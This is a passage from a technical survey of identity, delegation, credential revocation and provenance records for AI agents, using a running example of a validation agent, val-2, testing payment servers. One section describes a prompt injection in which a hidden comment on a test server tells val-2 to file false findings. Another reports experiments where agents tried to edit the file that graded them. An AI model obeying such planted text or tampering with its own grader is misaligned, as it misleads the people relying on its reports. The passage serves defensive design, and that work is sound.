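The "iss" field names the server that issued the token, "aud" identifies the service it is for, and "scope" lists what it permits. The outer "act" identifies the agent presenting the token, and the inner "act" identifies the previous agent in the chain. An auditor can therefore see that engineer-17 delegated to val-2, which delegated to probe-7. With the borrowed token, the same log would contain only "engineer-17".

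The chain is more useful to an auditor than to pay-03. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Darinor calls this a delegation chain that "nobody enforces yet". If the company stopped trusting val-2 at 02:12, pay-03 could not properly refuse probe-7's token on the grounds that val-2 appears in it. The authorisation server would have to stop issuing such tokens and withdraw those already in use.

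Token exchange has two further weaknesses. Otsuka and colleagues say that each step in a chain must narrow the permitted actions, so probe-7 should not be able to do anything that val-2 could not, but token exchange leaves this to the authorisation server's policy. Also, val-2 does not sign its own entry in the chain. The authorisation server writes the whole token, so a faulty or compromised server could invent a delegation.

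Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares ordinary "bearer" tokens to cash, because in many systems anyone who holds one can use it. If a thief found probe-7's bearer token in a log file, pay-03 would record the thief's traffic as probe-7's, including a convincing chain back to the engineer. OAuth already has a method that ties a token to a private key, so the token alone is not enough, and its working group has been discussing another that uses signed web requests.

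Two earlier works did much to bring delegation into the debate about AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth and its login layer, OpenID Connect, with agent-specific credentials, so that a person could restrict an agent's authority and an auditor could trace its actions back to that person. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, then published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). Darinor reports that the foundation wants delegated authority to replace impersonation. The foundation's method of getting human consent is to send a request to the user's own device. Otsuka and colleagues object that people cannot answer as fast as agents work. An engineer asleep at 02:10, for example, could approve val-2's tests only in advance.

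### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Token exchange works best where everybody trusts one authorisation server. When val-2 reports a flaw to a software maker in another country, the two companies may not share one. A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is a name that its owner creates from a public key without asking a central registrar. It points to a public document that lists its keys. A *verifiable credential* is an issuer's signed statement about whoever holds the name, for example that an agent belongs to a certain company. Both follow standards from the World Wide Web Consortium.

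*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an authentication system for agents built from these two parts. It has four roles. The controller, in this example the company, sets up the agent's identity. The issuer, an industry testing body, checks claims about the agent. The holder is the agent itself, val-2. The verifier is another agent, the software maker's intake agent, which checks the holder's identity.

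1. The company generates a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*, creates a DID for val-2 from them, and registers it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.
2. Val-2 signs a request listing its claims, such as "validation agent, run by this company". The testing body checks the claims and signs them, which produces the credential *cred*.
3. When val-2 gets in touch, the intake agent replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
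4. Val-2 signs the credential and the nonce together. Xu and colleagues write this as *vp* ← Present(*cred*, *nonce*, *sk*), where *vp* is the resulting presentation.
5. The intake agent looks up val-2's DID, checks val-2's signature with the public key it finds there, and checks the testing body's signature on the credential.

The nonce prevents replay. Someone who recorded val-2's answer last week cannot reuse it, because this week's nonce is different.

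A credential issued in January may be out of date by June, so Xu and colleagues add a second challenge, in which the verifier asks for evidence of the agent's current condition, such as its context and workload. Their practical reason is that some systems let each agent advertise its abilities on a public "agent card", and the security company Trustwave showed that a malicious agent could attract most of the tasks by exaggerating on its card, without ever failing an identity check. AgentDID also draws on watermarks in text written by language models, which can help to check the model an agent claims to use.

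Xu and colleagues call the system secure if an attacker who controls some of the agents and the network has only a negligible chance of making an honest verifier accept a false identity or state. This assumes that the controller and the issuer do their jobs correctly. The software maker still has to trust the testing body, although the paper's subtitle describes the authentication as "trustless", but it no longer needs a registrar that both companies share. In tests on Sepolia, a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, operations took seconds and cost under one US dollar. That would be acceptable for a few flaw reports a day, but less so for an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived helpers, each with its own registration.

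A DID with no credential proves only that somebody holds a key. Anyone can create a thousand of them, so three confirmations from three DIDs may all come from one attacker. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, start from this threat. They assume that attackers can see the whole network, register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost. Their ABCD Framework describes an agent in four layers:

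| Layer | What it records | For val-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: algorithmic fingerprint | The model's design and origin, including a hash | The hash of the model val-2 is supposed to run |
| B: behavioural fingerprint | Measured performance over time | Val-2's usual pattern of results on known tests |
| C: cryptographic identity | A DID and its keys | The name and key with which val-2 signs |
| D: delegation | A time-limited grant from a responsible person | The engineer's thirty-day grant for harmless tests |

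Ramil and colleagues criticise earlier schemes that put a model's hash in the agent's public document and rely on an outside issuer to confirm it. Under these schemes, an agent could register honestly, build a good reputation and then switch to a malicious model. Layer B should catch the switch, because the agent's behaviour would no longer match the model in layer A. Ramil and colleagues describe SPIFFE as complementary, since it identifies the machine or container an agent runs in and could sit underneath layer C.

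The design by Ramil and colleagues would be difficult to apply to val-2. If an outside developer hosts the model, the company cannot compute the hash for layer A and has to trust the developer to report it, so the design again depends on an outside party, which they wanted to avoid. They also leave out trusted hardware to keep the design widely usable, so detecting a switched model depends largely on changes in behaviour. But the triage experiment by Tsegai and colleagues showed that reorganising an agent's work can change its results sharply even when the model stays the same. A change in val-2's results might therefore come from either a new model or just a new prompt.

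Layer D matters most for accountability because it ties the agent's actions to a person who cannot easily deny the grant. It does not depend on blockchains, and a company could get much the same result from a signed OAuth delegation. Ramil and colleagues justify DIDs on the grounds that agents may multiply and disappear quickly across platforms that do not trust one another and share no registrar. Because val-2's own company has such a registrar, the argument applies mainly to reports that leave the company.

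### Combined architectures

None of these parts covers the whole path from an agent's name to an audit. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines several of them into the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Some writers expand the acronym as "AI Identity Management System". AIMS defines no new protocol and, like NIST's project, builds on existing standards. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, says the field has an "assembly gap" and no shortage of standards.

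AIMS arranges the work in layers, each relying on the ones below. In the pay-03 case, val-2 gets exactly one identifier, which may be its SPIFFE name. After the company has checked val-2's program and surroundings, val-2 receives a short-lived credential, which it uses to authenticate to the authorisation server. The server issues an access token for pay-03 that names both val-2 and the engineer. If several small services inside pay-03 handle the request, they pass along a *transaction token* that is valid only for that request, so a thief who finds it in a crash report cannot use it to start another test. A monitoring layer above these can cut access when the risk changes.

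For a single delegation, AIMS puts the engineer in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", whereas RFC 8693 puts the agent in "act". This difference could confuse an auditor. Lombardo lists a follow-up draft that uses "act" for agents in transaction tokens. Software that reconstructs events from several logs will have to recognise both conventions.

Under AIMS, an engineer's click on an "approve" button shown by val-2 does not authorise anything by itself. Val-2 must turn the click into a grant that the authorisation server issues and others can verify, because otherwise the only record of the approval would come from the agent that requested it. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that existing standards do not handle approval in the middle of a task well. In a newer draft that Lombardo describes, pay-03 would issue a signed challenge when a request needs extra permission, and an authorisation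 server would obtain the approval and issue a token for that one transaction.

The draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs. Each entry must record at least the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action requested, the decision, the time, a number that links related requests, any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. With such a log, an auditor could establish that val-2 wrote to the findings database at 02:14 with the engineer's authority. These fields are designed for access decisions and do not include the model, the prompts or the content of the finding, so a company that uses findings as evidence has to record more.

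Kasselman and colleagues published the third revision of their draft in July 2026. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the work and replaced it with its own draft, according to the original draft's IETF page, but AIMS is still some way from being a standard. At a meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the reviewer Yaron Sheffer supported the project but said the text felt more like a "shopping list of standards" and that it was unclear how its workload and OAuth parts fit together. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the security sections were unfinished. The July revision fills them in, but mostly by referring readers to the security advice in the standards it combines, which leaves open what can go wrong when those standards are used together.

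Two other proposals, developed independently, are both called AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's proposal would extend OAuth, so it belongs with the delegation tokens. Hardt (2026) defines a separate protocol in *AAuth Protocol*. In the project's introduction, *AAuth*, Hardt argues that programs making web requests need an identity of their own, which OAuth does not give them.

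Hardt's protocol builds on signed web requests and offers four ways to decide on access. In the simplest, the findings database would decide from val-2's identity alone. In the two-party version, the database manages the authorisation itself. The three-party and four-party versions add more servers, and the four-party version is meant for organisations that link their systems. A separate layer of rules for governing agents can be added to any of the four.

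Neither of the two proposals called AAuth is a standard. The IETF's page for Hardt's May revision lists the standards track as its goal but shows no IETF group or stream responsible for it. Another revision, *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), followed in August, and Flanagan reports that the proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Rosenberg and White's AAuth is also an individual Internet-Draft. A supplier who promises "AAuth support" should therefore specify which proposal and revision it means.

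### How the designs compare

| Design | What a valid credential proves | Whom the checker must trust | Use between organisations | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | A process that passed certain checks received this name and key | The issuing service and the platform that supplies facts about the process | Only where one side agrees to trust the other's issuer, or a shared platform | Usually nothing about a person, though a name may expose internal teams |
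| Delegation tokens (RFC 8693) | An authorisation server accepted that this agent acts for this person | The authorisation server, for the whole chain | Possible with further exchanges between servers | The person's identifier, to each service that can read the token |
| DIDs and credentials (AgentDID, ABCD) | The agent holds this key, and an issuer signed these claims | The issuer, and whoever set up the agent's keys | Yes, this is their main purpose | A fixed DID lets services link one agent's activities, and ABCD adds a responsible person |
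| AIMS | The same as the workload and delegation parts it combines | Every issuer and server in the combination | Yes, through a chain of token exchanges | The same as delegation tokens, with advice to disclose as little as possible |
| AAuth (Hardt) | The agent signed this request with its own key | Depends on which of the four modes is in use | Yes, in the federated mode | Depends on which identity claims a service obtains |

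For val-2's work inside the company, workload identity with token exchange is probably enough. The company already runs an authority that all its systems trust, and a blockchain would add cost without giving the auditor much more information. The case for DIDs is stronger when val-2 reports to outsiders who share no platform or server with the company.

Every design involves a trade-off in the last column. Kasselman and colleagues recommend opaque tokens where privacy matters. Because pay-03 can't interpret such a token, it has to query the authorisation server. The server can then limit what it discloses about the engineer, but each query also reveals to the server that a service is checking the token. With DIDs, val-2 could use a new DID for each software maker, but that would again make one agent look like several.

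### Why a correctly identified agent can still be misled

A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Suppose an attacker already controls a minor web server, web-12, which val-2 is due to test. The attacker adds a hidden comment to the server's reply, saying that test policy has changed and that val-2 must record all nine of the company's payment servers as confirmed exploitable. If val-2 follows this instruction, the isolation rule cuts off all nine.

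Every identity check in this attack succeeds. The issuing service examined the right program, val-2 holds its own key, the engineer's grant is genuine and val-2 has permission to write findings. The hostile text arrived after those checks and did not alter the program, the key or the model. Otsuka and colleagues make the general point that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

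Careful design can limit the damage when text manipulates an agent's language model. AIMS bars the model from accessing the agent's credentials, so no text can make it print them. The key can still be misused, because val-2's other code will sign any finding the model sends it. *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* (Bu, 2026) proposes a firmer separation, in which the component that uses credentials enforces its own narrower policy even if the planning component has been manipulated.

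In val-2's case, that component could refuse to write "confirmed" unless the target had called back with a random value created for that test. The comment on web-12 would then have no effect, because the nine payment servers never called back. But the attacker could change the comment to say that web-12's own flaw is a known false alarm that needs no test. A report of "not exploitable" has no callback to check, so val-2 could sign it under its own name with the engineer's full authority and leave the attacker's server alone.

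## Designs for issuing, renewing and revoking agent credentials

If the company discovers that val-2 signed a false report about web-12, it has to stop val-2 from filing more findings and decide what to do about those already on file. Both jobs are much easier if the company has kept track of val-2 from the start. Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity, and Booth and colleagues list the issue, update and revocation of agents' keys among their open questions. The company therefore has to assemble a process from recent drafts and older certificate standards. It could divide the decisions like this:

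| Stage | Who decides | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The engineer applies and the head of security approves | Name, owner, purpose, model, prompts, permitted tools, end date |
| Admission | A tester from another team runs the tests and the head of security accepts the result | The tests, the results and the exact configuration tested |
| Issue | The issuing service, under rules set by the head of security | Credential number, holder, limits, expiry time |
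| Renewal | The issuing service if nothing has changed, otherwise the head of security | The result of each comparison and any retest |
| Suspension | The engineer or the analyst on duty | Time, reason and who ordered it |
| Revocation | The analyst on duty | Time of revocation, estimated time of compromise, credentials withdrawn |
| Retirement | The engineer and the head of security | Reason, and where the old findings and public keys are |

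### Registration with a named owner

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend settling an agent's owner, business purpose, permitted tools and risk class before issuing it a credential. The register should also list facts that an ordinary program's entry doesn't need, such as where the agent keeps its memory and whether it may create other agents. Val-2 hands work to probe-7, so the last of these matters here. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy paperwork leads people to run agents without registering them, so registering an agent should be easier than borrowing somebody's key.

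The register's contents must also reach the findings database and pay-03. Many companies already do this for staff accounts with SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a protocol for creating, updating and removing user accounts in other services. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new type of record for agents. Val-2's record would need a unique name, a display name and a flag that shows whether the agent is active.

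The list of owners is optional, however, and an owner may be a group or another agent. The draft's sample record, for a tour guides' agent, has no owner. A company that wants a named human owner must require one itself. The basic record also has no fields for the model, prompts or tools, so a company can use SCIM to notify other systems that val-2 exists, but it needs a fuller register to record those details. The draft is an individual proposal. *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), an earlier individual proposal, expired in April 2026.

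### Admission tests

Registration establishes who is responsible for val-2, but not whether its findings are accurate. Before those findings can trigger the isolation rule, a tester should run val-2 on some servers that have the flaw and some that don't, and count how often it misses the flaw and how often it reports one that isn't there.

Suppose val-2 tests 60 servers without the flaw and reports none of them as exploitable. If its true rate of false confirmations is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of 60 clean results is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 6%, so a perfect score is still consistent with a false-confirmation rate of up to about 6%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the same bound in a worked example about an invented refund agent, and a bound of 13.7% for 25 clean tests. For an agent that files 200 findings an hour, a 6% rate could mean as many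 as 12 false confirmations an hour. Lowering the bound below 1% requires 368 clean tests.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, Srivastava does not accept test results that come only from the team that built the system. The person who approves the system must also be independent of the evaluators and the business owners. This is sensible for val-2, because the vulnerability team presumably wants its own agent in service.

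### How much a stolen credential exposes

Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority only when a specific action requires it. Val-2's workload certificate would then prove only which program is making the request, and val-2 would need a separate token for each test.

Suppose a thief copies the credential with which val-2 writes to the findings database. If the thief files *r* findings an hour, the credential has *L* hours left, and the company takes *D* hours to notice the theft and make every service refuse the credential, the number of forged findings is *r* × min(*L*, *D*). At val-2's pace of 200 an hour, a theft just after issue gives these figures:

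| Credential's lifetime | Forged findings if nobody notices | Forged findings if revocation takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 200 |
| 30 days | 144,000 | 1,200 |

A theft at a random moment would on average produce half the number in the middle column. All the figures assume the thief works no faster than val-2, so the database has to enforce that limit.

Revocation hardly matters for a credential that lasts 15 minutes. The IETF's *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* covers authorities that publish no revocation information for short-lived certificates, because these expire before anyone could detect a problem, report it and distribute the revocation. But 50 forged findings in that time are more than enough to isolate all nine payment servers. The isolation rule therefore needs its own limit, such as isolating at most one payment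 server an hour without a person's approval.

Short credential lifetimes also do little against an intruder who controls val-2's machine, because the machine will keep passing the identity check and receiving new credentials. After 30 days, the total could again reach 144,000.

A common objection to these designs is that they make the issuing service a single point of failure, and short lifetimes make this worse. If val-2 renews its 15-minute credential halfway through, it will be left without a valid credential between 7.5 and 15 minutes after the service fails. A 30-day credential renewed the same way would last at least 15 days. Running several copies of the service makes an outage less likely but doesn't protect against a break-in, which could let an attacker issue credentials in any agent's name.

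Decentralised credentials avoid the central service, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that agents have no widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates. Without a central provider, there is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Within one company, a central issuer is probably the better choice. If that issuer goes down, a payment server can usually wait an hour for its test, but an attacker might cause the outage to prevent the test, so an outage should raise an alarm.

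### Renewal and the changes that need a fresh check

At renewal, the company must check that the approved version of val-2 is still running and that the admission tests still apply to it. A program can do the first check quickly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that, just before each run, compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with the values recorded at set-up, and blocks the run if any differ. The design has run only in simulation. It also does not repeat the check for other agents that the request reaches later, so val-2 might pass while probe-7 runs with altered instructions.

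The second check takes longer, and the company needs it only after certain changes:

| Change | Why the old tests may no longer apply | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It can alter every judgement val-2 makes | Repeat all admission tests before its findings trigger the rule again |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the same model) | Behaviour changes although the model's name may not | Treat it as a new version |
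| New or altered tool | Val-2 may gain access, or get different results from the same access | Approve the access again and repeat the tests that use the tool |
| Changed prompt | A short edit can change what val-2 counts as proof | Have a person review it, and retest unless it is clearly trivial |
| Accumulated memory | Val-2 changes a little after every run | Restore an approved copy, or retest after a fixed number of runs |

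Some of these changes happen without any action by the company. Surapani and colleagues point out that an outside tool server can change its descriptions, which may widen what an agent can do even though nobody has installed new code. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds changes in the agent's environment, such as the payment servers moving to different software. An old test score can look stable even though the conditions under which the agent was tested no longer hold.

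To tell whether a new model has changed val-2, the company can follow *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which proposes running the old version several times to see how much its results vary, then swapping the model and keeping everything else the same. If the old val-2 confirms between 38 and 41 of 50 known flaws and the new one confirms 33, the difference is larger than the usual variation. A score of 48 would be an improvement, but it would also count as a change, and the company should start a new track record.

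Constant rechecking could be too burdensome, so Srivastava proposes that each test result list the components it depends on and how critical each one is. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the result, a minor change requires a retest, and a small patch requires only human review. The requirements are lighter for less critical components. In the refund example, a small change to the prompt left all four sets of evidence valid.

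That example is invented, and nobody has shown that the scheme works at scale. It also relies on somebody judging the size of a change beforehand, which is difficult with language models. In the triage experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, just reorganising the agent's work changed the results sharply. Srivastava also does not model how many small changes add up, as they do in an agent's memory, and leaves each organisation to set a limit.

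Some evidence suggests that tracking what each decision depends on can take little computing time. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) tested software that records the evidence behind each of an agent's decisions and rechecks only those affected when evidence changes. Each check took microseconds, although everything ran on one machine and the developers wrote the checks themselves. For val-2, even 368 admission tests would take less than two hours at 200 an hour. Most of the cost is likely to be staff time spent maintaining realistic test servers and working out what depends on what.

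### Agents that keep learning

An agent that is supposed to learn needs a check that allows some changes. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a frozen part and a changing part. The frozen part contains the agent's purpose, forbidden actions and a limit on its authority. A hash of this part, *H*, serves as the agent's identity, and anyone can recompute it when the agent starts. Memory, model weights, skills and tool versions are outside the hash and may change freely.

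A separate program, the gate, checks the effects of each action the agent proposes, regardless of how the agent labels it, and allows the action only if those effects stay under the ceiling. It can also refuse a combination of individually permitted actions, such as reading a secret and then sending it over the network. The agent may tighten its own limits, but only the operator can loosen them, by signing an update that produces a new *H*.

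Over a run of *n* checks, the probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority is at most

δ_A(*n*) + δ_impl + δ_hash

where δ_A(*n*) is the probability that the gate misjudges an action at least once, δ_impl that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash that someone substitutes a different frozen part without detection. The proof rests on there being no other way for a forbidden action to get through. Learning changes what the agent proposes, but the same gate still checks every proposal. This assumes that the learning part cannot write to the frozen part or to the gate.

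Qin and colleagues tested the gate on software repairs with two small models. Without the gate, the agents tried to edit the file that graded them in 27% of runs with one model and 31% with the other, and in all 12 runs on each model's hardest task. No such edits went through when the gate was in place. They then tried 32 ways of disguising a forbidden action. A filter that checked only names and stated intentions let 75% through, while a gate that also checked which files the program opened blocked them all. The tests covered only actions on files, and Qin and colleagues do not claim to have a reliable gate for open-ended actions.

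The design protects systems from val-2 much better than it protects the quality of val-2's evidence. A false finding adds an entry to the findings database just as a true one does. Val-2 might also learn to dismiss real flaws after a run of false alarms, and *H* would stay the same. The company should therefore label each finding with a version number for val-2's learned part and repeat the admission tests at intervals.

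Behavioural tests cannot prove which model is running. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 24 multiple-choice questions three times. Both models answered every question correctly each time, so the test would not have detected a secret swap between them. Behavioural tests can indicate that an agent has changed, but establishing its identity requires a signed record.

### Suspension, revocation and retirement

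At 02:20 the engineer suspects that someone has copied val-2's credential. An on-off flag is too crude for this case, and in the draft by Wahl and colleagues each service decides what "inactive" means. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes five states: established, active, suspended, quarantined and archived. Suspension is an ordinary pause, during which services should withdraw the agent's tokens. Quarantine is for security investigations. Services must then block all access and withdraw all tokens, and nobody may edit the agent's record, because investigators may need it as evidence.

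The record includes the time of each change of state, the person or agent that ordered it and, optionally, a reason. An agent normally goes from quarantine to suspension before anyone reinstates it. SCIM is too slow for emergencies because services may check for updates only occasionally. If the findings database checked once an hour, a thief could file up to 200 more findings after the quarantine. Kushwaha therefore recommends alerting services immediately through a separate system.

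Archiving is permanent, so nobody can quietly restore authority that the company has withdrawn. If val-2's job still needs doing, the company registers a new agent. The company should keep val-2's record and its public keys, which are needed to check the signatures on old findings. Where privacy law is a concern, Kushwaha prefers removing the owner's personal data to deleting the whole record.

Many agents keep running after the session or person that authorised them is gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes tokens that remain valid after the consent for them has ended, and finds almost no work on revoking them. Making tokens expire quickly would help, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that this works poorly for long-running agents.

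The conflict is smaller if val-2's identity lasts for years and its credentials for minutes. Val-2 can then renew its credentials during a long test, but only while the engineer's thirty-day grant is in force. If the engineer leaves the company, val-2 should be suspended until somebody else accepts responsibility for it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and lists a change of owner among the changes that ordinarily void an agent's approval. Repeating every technical test seems excessive if the agent has not changed, but the new owner should at least confirm its purpose and limits. Kushwaha's draft also gives each agent an end date, so an administrator can search for agents still marked active after that date.

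### Reopening decisions based on old findings

Revoking val-2's credential at 02:20 stops further forged findings, but it does not reconnect pay-03, which the rule isolated at 02:15, or reopen a ticket that someone closed because of a forged "not exploitable" finding. To undo the damage, the company has to know when each finding was written, when the compromise began and which decisions used the affected findings.

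A thief with val-2's signing key can put any date on a finding, so the company needs a date from someone else. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a service that receives the hash of a document and returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The service never sees the document, but its statement proves that the document existed by then. Under Pinkas's *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, a signature counts as made under a valid certificate if the timestamp comes before both the certificate's expiry and its revocation. The company can therefore revoke val-2's certificate without discarding years of genuine findings.

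The date of revocation is usually too late to separate legitimate signatures from malicious ones, because the thief had the key before anyone noticed. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the standard for certificates, provides a separate "invalidity date" for the known or suspected time of compromise. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* instead tells certificate authorities to backdate the revocation itself, to support software that relies on the revocation date, and acknowledges that this departs from the standard. The certificate authority GlobalSign describes a similar practice for signed programs, in which the owner of a stolen key sets the revocation date between the last legitimate signature and the first malicious one.

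For security decisions, the company should keep both the estimated time of compromise and the actual time of revocation. It needs the first to identify which findings are now doubtful, and the second to check whether the isolation rule followed policy when it acted. If the estimated time of compromise replaced the revocation time, the rule would appear to have broken policy, even though the credential was still valid when the rule accepted it and nobody had discovered the theft.

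Suppose the company finds an intruder on val-2's machine and revokes val-2's credentials at 14:00. The last inspection that found the machine clean was at 06:00, and the first trace of the intruder is from 09:00. The company can still trust findings timestamped before 06:00. At 200 findings an hour, it has reason to doubt 600 from the three uncertain hours and 1,000 from the five hours after the first trace, or 1,600 in total. If it had used only the revocation time as the cutoff, it would have doubted none of them.

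It can investigate some of the 1,600 findings before others. If each decision's record lists the hashes of the findings behind it, a program can search for the affected decisions. Without those hashes, somebody would have to go through every security decision since 06:00. The search must also include findings by other agents that used val-2's results. It might show that 4 isolations and 90 closed tickets relied on the doubtful findings, and that the rest of the findings had not yet led to any decision. In Srivastava's scheme, the software reports that a decision needs review, and the person with authority over it decides what to do.

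The company should review the closed tickets first, because people notice when a payment server is offline but may never look again at a flaw that val-2 has called harmless. An agent on a clean machine can repeat the test for each ticket, and the company can then confirm or reverse the decision. Published warnings are harder to reverse. The company can issue a correction, but customers may already have shut down their own servers, and the company has no record of those decisions.

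## Designs for recording which model and tools produced the evidence

A search for every finding that relied on a faulty exploit library works only if each finding's record names the library and its version. Val-2's credential doesn't provide that information, because it proves only who filed a finding, not what val-2 used to reach it. Software makers have long had the same problem, since customers may want to know which source code went into a program and which machine built it. Most of the methods for recording those facts need little change to cover an agent's findings.

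### Methods from the software supply chain

*in-toto* is an open framework for signed statements about how a file was made. Each statement has a *subject* (the file's name and hash) and a *predicate* (the facts claimed about it). For a program, the predicate might list the source code, the compiler and the build machine. For val-2, the subject would be the finding and the predicate would list the model, prompts, tools and inputs. Because the subject includes a hash, nobody can attach the statement to a different finding. The framework also lets a project's owner sign a list of required steps and who may perform each one. The isolation rule could then reject a finding that skipped a required second test.

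SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can rely on such a statement. It defines its levels for software builds and has none for findings, but the build levels translate fairly directly:

| Level | Requirement for a software build | Equivalent for val-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the program was built exists | Val-2 lists its own model, prompts and tools |
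| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | The service that runs val-2 writes and signs the list |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Neither val-2's model nor its tools can reach the signing key or another run's data |

Level 1 helps with accidental errors, such as those caused by a faulty library, but not with a hijacked agent, which could list anything. At level 3, the hidden comment on web-12 could not make val-2 change the record of which model and tools it used, but it could still make val-2 write a false finding.

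Many programs come out identical when built twice, so a sceptic can check a build by repeating it and comparing hashes. An agent's run is harder to check this way because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A list of the model and tools val-2 used is therefore not enough to reproduce its finding, and the record also has to preserve what val-2 observed.

*Sigstore* is a set of services for signing without long-lived keys. Val-2 would create a new key pair, prove its identity to a certificate authority and receive a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. It would sign the finding, record the signature in a log and delete the private key. The log entry shows that val-2 signed while the certificate was valid, so an auditor can still check the signature years later. The engineer can watch the log for signatures made in val-2's name when val-2 was not running.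 Entries in Sigstore's public log would reveal when the company was testing its servers, so the company would probably run a private log instead.

*Model signing* applies the same idea to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer hashes each model file and signs the list of hashes, so anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against the signed list. An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of the models, datasets and libraries in a system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, both have sections for AI. The evidence record covers only what val-2 used on one night. The inventory also lists components that val-2 contains but did not use that night, so it can identify agents that contain a faulty library even if they have not used it yet.

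### Binding an agent to its tools

If somebody gave val-2 a web browser tomorrow, its certificate would normally remain valid. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this "silent capability escalation" and proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change. The certificate contains the model's provider, name and version, and a hash of the full list of tools:

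*M* = SHA-256(canonical({(*id*ᵢ, *version*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)}))

Here *h*ᵢ is the hash of tool *i* and *P*ᵢ is its permissions. "Canonical" means the software writes the list in one fixed order and format, so the same tools always give the same *M*. Whenever val-2 requests access, the checker recomputes *M* from val-2's current tools and refuses if the result differs from the value in the certificate. A person or organisation must then authorise the new set. Changes in val-2's memory or conversation do not affect *M*, so ordinary work does not require a new approval.

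The checker should get the list of current tools from the service that launches them rather than from val-2, because a hijacked val-2 could send the old list. Zhou's certificate also has no field for the system prompt, so the company should add one.

Tools that the company cannot inspect are a bigger problem. If a tool's source code is open, *h*ᵢ is the hash of that code. If the code is closed, Zhou hashes only the tool's public description (its name, version and request format). A supplier could then replace the code without changing the description, and *M* would stay the same.

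In the basic version, a check took 97 microseconds, but the checker has to see the whole tool list. A software maker that receives val-2's reports doesn't need to know every tool the company uses. Zhou's enhanced version uses signatures that let an agent prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Checks in that version took 13.8 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the four minutes val-2 spent on pay-03.

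### A complete evidence record

Here is a full record for the pay-03 finding, with invented values and shortened hashes. The first block corresponds to the subject of an in-toto statement, and the blocks from "agent" to "time" correspond to its predicate.

```
finding
  id:                finding-0412
  claim:             flaw in pay-03's web software is
                     exploitable from the internet
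  hash:              sha256:7be1...
agent
  name:              spiffe://company.example/validation/val-2
  configuration:     sha256:91d4...
  instance:          started 01:55 on machine test-04
owner
  person:            engineer-17
  grant:             harmless tests, 30 days, sha256:c07a...
  policy:            validation rules, version 7
model
  provider:          outside developer
  version:           model-m, dated release of 14 September
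  weights:           hash not available
  basis:             provider's response, sha256:e65b...
prompt:              sha256:20fc...
tools
  scanner:           version 8.2, sha256:b3a9...
  exploit library:   version 3.1, sha256:4d70...
target
  server:            pay-03
  running software:  build 5.6.1, process started 2 November
  tested from:       outside the company network
inputs
  scanner flag:      sha256:f812...
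  flaw description:  sha256:06de...
observations
  attempts:          1
  callback:          02:14:09, correct random value
  server responses:  sha256:a94c...
time
  start and end:     02:10:04 to 02:14:11
  previous record:   sha256:38e2...
signature
  signer:            service that runs val-2
  covers:            everything above
outside timestamp
  time:              02:14:13
  covers:            the signature
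```

Val-2's language model writes only the claim. The service that runs val-2 fills in the rest of the record and signs it, as in SLSA level 3. The record separates the claim from the observations because the claim is a conclusion and may be wrong even if the callback was real.

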